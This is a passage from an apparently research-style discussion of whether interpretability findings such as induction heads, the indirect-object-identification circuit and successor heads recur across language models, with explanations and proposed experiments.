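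Changing the data also changed how much the models benefited from earlier text, in the same direction as the induction scores. We would expect this if the heads improve prediction, but repetitive training text could also increase the benefit in some other way. The experiment is also limited because every run still contained plenty of repetition. Aoyama and colleagues ran a harsher test with artificial text and found that induction heads never formed when the earlier continuation was rarely the right one to copy.

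Nobody has reported a similar experiment on the IOI circuit, and the timing of its heads counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Tigges and colleagues link their results to the "quantization model" of neural scaling, in which models learn skills in order of how often they are useful. Because all Pythia models train on the same text, this ordering could explain why models of different sizes learn a skill at about the same time. But name movers emerge after 2 to 8 billion tokens, hardly later than induction heads. If they helped only with IOI sentences, we would expect them to emerge much later.

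Name movers probably help in many other contexts, as their reuse for colours in GPT-2 medium suggests. How often a head improves a prediction matters for transfer, and this can be much more often than the sentences researchers used to find it appear. This may be why name movers recur more reliably than the full circuit.

Researchers could test whether the rarity of IOI sentences keeps the full circuit from recurring by training several seeds of a small model on text with many more of them. If it does, duplicate token heads and S-inhibition heads should form earlier and in more of the seeds. If the seeds still differed as much as before, rarity would not be the explanation.

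### The number of parts

A mechanism with more parts has more ways to be incomplete. If each part had an independent 90% chance of recurring, the seven classes of the IOI circuit would recur together only 48% of the time (0.9⁷), while a two-part mechanism such as induction would recur whole 81% of the time (0.9²). This difference seems to roughly match the contrast that researchers found.

The parts of a circuit depend on each other, however. An S-inhibition head changes where name movers attend, so training is unlikely to produce one in a model without name movers. Singh and colleagues showed that in induction, token matching and answer copying likewise develop together because neither helps much alone.

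How often the whole circuit recurs depends on whether its classes tend to be missing from the same models. Suppose each of the seven classes recurs in 90% of models. If the same 10% of models lack all seven, the whole circuit also recurs in 90%. If instead 70% of models each lack exactly one class, with each class missing equally often, only 30% have the whole circuit. The possible range for seven parts is therefore 30 to 90%, compared with 80 to 90% for two.

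One part can also replace another. In Pythia-160M, for example, induction heads seem to replace the missing duplicate token heads. Suppose either class is enough, and each class of head is present in 90% of models, independently of the others. Then at least one of the two is present in 99% of models (1 − 0.1²). If the circuit also needs S-inhibition heads and name movers, the figure falls to 80% (0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9), almost the same as for two-part induction. The number of classes, seven, matters less if a model needs only three steps and can carry out one of them in two ways.

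The missing parts fit this explanation better than the idea that each part is lost independently. The three steps recur reliably, while the parts that are missing or changed are mostly duplicate token heads, negative name movers and backup name movers. These heads apparently either aren't needed for the task or can be used in more than one way. The number of parts probably matters most in circuits where no part can replace another.

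The ten seeds of Pythia-160M could be used to test whether the classes in the circuit occur independently. If they do, the share of seeds with the whole circuit should be about the product of the shares with each class. Ten seeds would be enough to detect only a large departure from that product, but if some seeds had nearly every class and others had almost none, the classes would clearly not be independent.

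### The number of workable solutions

Training may also produce different mechanisms because several would work equally well. This is easiest to study in small networks whose possible solutions mathematicians can list. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group. One example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. A network can solve this by choosing a whole number k from 1 to 56 and working with rotations:

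1. It represents a and b as rotations by 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113.
2. It combines them into one rotation by 2πk(a + b)/113.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score 2 · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score. Any of the 56 values of k works, and a network can use several at once by adding their scores. If it uses five, there are about 3.8 million possible combinations. Two networks could easily use the same algorithm without sharing any value of k.

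The method extends to other groups, with larger matrices in place of rotations. Such a set of matrices is called a representation, and each group has a fixed list of basic ones. Chughtai and colleagues examined seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds for each combination. All the networks used this three-step method, which is further evidence against judging a mechanism by its number of parts.

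Networks with the same architecture and training data learned different representations depending on the random seed. Of 50 networks trained on the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, most learned two representations and some learned more. The choice wasn't completely random, since some representations were common and one of the six non-trivial ones never appeared. Simpler representations tended to appear more often, but this did not hold in every case.

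Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for weak universality, which means that models follow the same principles but differ somewhat arbitrarily in the details. They also describe it as evidence against strong universality, which would mean that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits.

The IOI results look similar. A model can detect the repeated name with duplicate token heads or induction heads, and it can discard that name by steering the name movers away from it or by lowering its logit directly. The models differ in exactly these two steps. But researchers learned of most of these alternatives by finding them in other models, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if they had listed the alternatives in advance. Models can also perform induction in more than one way, since GPT-2 models can use position information instead of a previous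 token head.

### Many circuits in one model

For real language models, nobody can list all the solutions or even be sure that a model has only one circuit for a task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. The explanations of the tiny networks in that study were usually not identifiable.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looked for alternative circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2. It first searched for a small set of connections that does the task while all the others carry zeros, then searched again with a penalty for choosing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, which is 4.1% of the connections found in either circuit. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence.

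The team concludes that mechanisms in language models are inherently non-unique. The evidence for alternatives is strong, but the circuits still overlap more than chance would predict. Even with the penalty, they shared twice as many connections as the roughly 46 expected for two random circuits of these sizes. In 20 searches without the penalty, 20 connections appeared every time. Each search kept about 3% of all connections, so practically none would have appeared in all 20 by chance.

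The team intersected the circuits and eventually arrived at three connections that get 86.7% of the sentences right on their own. They run from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. In the full model, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct name. In the three-connection circuit, it receives no information about where to attend. It probably spreads its attention over the whole sentence and lowers the logit of "John" more than that of the other name because "John" occurs twice. If so, this circuit does the task by a different method from the one the full model mainly uses.

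Sufficiency in isolation is a weak test, especially when everything else is set to zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* shows how zeroing can mislead. Setting 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model to zero reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference. The neurons therefore did not seem to carry information about the particular city.

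The same study found better evidence of real alternatives in questions that take two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the values of 12 neurons often made three small models give the answer to the first step (Simba) instead of the second (Scar). The study tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Among 15 questions on which a model was less confident, 13 had two separate subsets that could each change the answer, compared with 4 of 13 on which it was more confident. The confidence cut-off was chosen by looking at the data, so the result only hints that mechanisms behind confident answers have fewer substitutes.

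The group tasks offer a cleaner prediction because they are about the same size. The clock has 113 elements, and five objects have 120 rearrangements. But the clock has 56 interchangeable solutions, while the rearrangements have only a handful, and networks clearly prefer some of those. Two networks trained on the clock should therefore choose the same solution less often than two trained on the rearrangements. If they agreed just as often, the number of solutions would not be a good guide to how much mechanisms vary.

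### The level of description

Induction may only seem to transfer better than the IOI circuit because it is defined more loosely. The steps of the IOI circuit also transfer across models, even though the list of heads that carry them out does not.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a scientific theory has to describe mechanisms at a level that doesn't vary between models. In their view, a statement about what a specific neuron does in a specific layer describes an implementation detail rather than a stable phenomenon. For the same reason, a description of induction would transfer less well if it specified the layer, or whether the head prefers the first or latest copy of a token.

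Whether a mechanism transfers can depend as much on what we describe as on how much detail we give. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small and head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium match if we describe their effect on the token they attend to, but not if we describe their effect on the answer. The two descriptions are equally detailed, but the first transfers because it leaves out which token the rest of the model makes the head attend to.

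A description that is too general can fit a network that works in some other way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this with a network that has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The team wrote down two algorithms for this and searched the network for neurons that behave like the intermediate values of each. They found perfect matches for both, and changing the matching neurons changed the output as the algorithm predicted, even though the two algorithms are incompatible as accounts of the same network.

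Biderman and colleagues point out that high-level mechanisms can vary widely between training runs, which leads to different behaviour in unusual cases. Describing a mechanism at a higher level therefore doesn't guarantee that the finding will transfer. A useful description should predict something that researchers did not use to write it, such as how the model responds to a new kind of sentence.

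If the level of description fully explains why induction recurs more often than the indirect-object-identification circuit, the difference should disappear when researchers hold both mechanisms to the same standard. They could test this on the ten seeds of Pythia-160M by checking, for each mechanism, whether heads with the right effect exist, whether the right heads feed into them, and whether those connections account for most of the behaviour. If induction still recurred more often on all three tests, something other than the level of description would have to explain the remaining difference.

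### A shared training recipe

Models may also share mechanisms because their developers trained them in similar ways. Models in one family usually have much the same architecture, training data and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the circuit was highly consistent across sizes, and a few attention heads wrote a signal that the task depends on. In models from other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier, and many components contributed to it.

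Anyone who studied only Qwen models could have concluded that all transformers compare numbers this way. The evidence for the IOI circuit has the same weakness, because much of it comes from different sizes of a single model family, Pythia.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the recipe matters, but the tokeniser is a plausible candidate. Some tokenisers split a number into single digits and others keep several digits together, so comparing 482 with 479 would involve different steps in different model families, even if the models were otherwise the same.

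Mechanisms can recur in models that don't share a training recipe. Induction heads appear in families with different data and tokenisers, and CPM-distilled, which learned only Chinese, has the central part of the IOI circuit, an S-inhibition head that steers name movers. A shared recipe also doesn't guarantee a match. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share their data and basic design, but their negative name movers have different effects, and some heads have no close counterpart in retrained copies of the same model.

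The training recipe probably matters most when a task has several good solutions, because details of the data or architecture can then favour one of them. If so, models trained with the same recipe but different seeds should differ less than models trained with different recipes. Researchers could test this by training two architectures on each of two datasets, with several seeds per combination, to see whether the mechanism depends on the architecture or the data. If models from the same combination differed as much as models from different combinations, the recipe would not explain the consistency within model families.

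### Successor heads

Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2", are a useful third case because they recur widely but do a very different job from induction heads. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The test for a successor head uses the head's weights instead of its attention pattern. It runs a token such as "Monday" through the model's input encoding and first MLP, multiplies the result by the head's OV matrix and converts it into logits. The head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. The test also covers numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals, months, letters and abbreviations, and a head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens.

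The models are more similar than the test requires. Gould and colleagues found that the successor head in Pythia-1.4B reads features that represent a number's last digit, so "2", "32" and "172" share a feature, which "February" and "second" also have. A simple classifier trained to read the last digit from numerals also gave the right value for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. The team reports similar features in the other models, which is evidence against the view that findings transfer only when their description is vague. However, the features did not let the team control the head's output for days or letters.

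The case also counts against a strict reading of Trott's criteria. Researchers defined successor heads with human concepts such as days and months, and the heads recur anyway. Recurrence seems to depend on whether an operation helps predict text, however people defined it. Successor heads help predict numbered lists and dates, as well as ordinary text. In a sample of 128 passages, examples of succession accounted for about 38% of the total reduction in prediction error from the successor head in Pythia-1.4B.

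Much of the rest came from the same head helping to complete acronyms, copying earlier tokens and promoting numbers larger than one already in the text. A successor head in another model might do only some of these things, so one of the head's functions recurs across models, but not necessarily all of them.

Successor heads did not form as suddenly as induction heads do, so a mechanism can recur across models without an abrupt change in training. The mechanism also does not have to stay in one head, since different heads acted as successor heads at different points in Pythia-160M's training.

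### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Induction heads and the IOI circuit differ in too many ways at once for the pair to settle the question. Successor heads help a little, but they share most of the advantages of induction heads:

| | Induction heads | IOI circuit | Successor heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the behaviour helps | Whenever text repeats | Rarely for the whole task, probably more often for its parts | Lists, dates and other sequences |
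| Main parts | Two heads | 26 heads in seven classes | One head and the first MLP |
| Known alternatives | Position information instead of a previous token head | Several at two of the three steps | Not studied |
| Usual definition | Behaviour of one head | Classes of heads and their connections | Effect of one head's weights |
| Evidence from unrelated families | Extensive | Partial | Three families |

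Induction heads and successor heads are often useful, have few parts and are loosely defined. Any of these traits could explain why they transfer more readily than the IOI circuit. A shared training recipe is the easiest explanation to discount for induction heads, but it may still explain some details of the IOI circuit.

Number tasks could provide a better contrast. Finding the successor of a number and comparing two numbers both depend on numerical order, but successor heads recur across model families and comparison circuits apparently don't. A successor head can work from a single token, while a comparison has to combine two numbers, which takes more steps and may allow more solutions. The existing results come from different models and tests, so researchers would first have to study both tasks in the same models with the same methods. If the contrast remained, it would be hard to attribute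 to the training recipe, because each model's recipe would be the same for both tasks.

Researchers could test whether usefulness or the number of parts matters more by adding two artificial rules to the training text of small models, one that takes two steps to apply and one that takes four. They would make each rule common in some datasets and rare in others, and train ten seeds on each dataset. The common four-step rule should recur more reliably than the rare two-step rule if usefulness matters more, and less reliably if the number of parts does.

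The number of ways to solve a task can change while the task stays almost the same. A model trained on IOI sentences that always repeat the second of the two names can find the answer by detecting the repetition or by choosing the first name. Training on both orders of names removes the second option without making IOI sentences rarer. If models trained from different random seeds then agreed more closely on one mechanism, the likely reason would be the loss of the alternative, since the task's frequency and the training recipe would have changed little.
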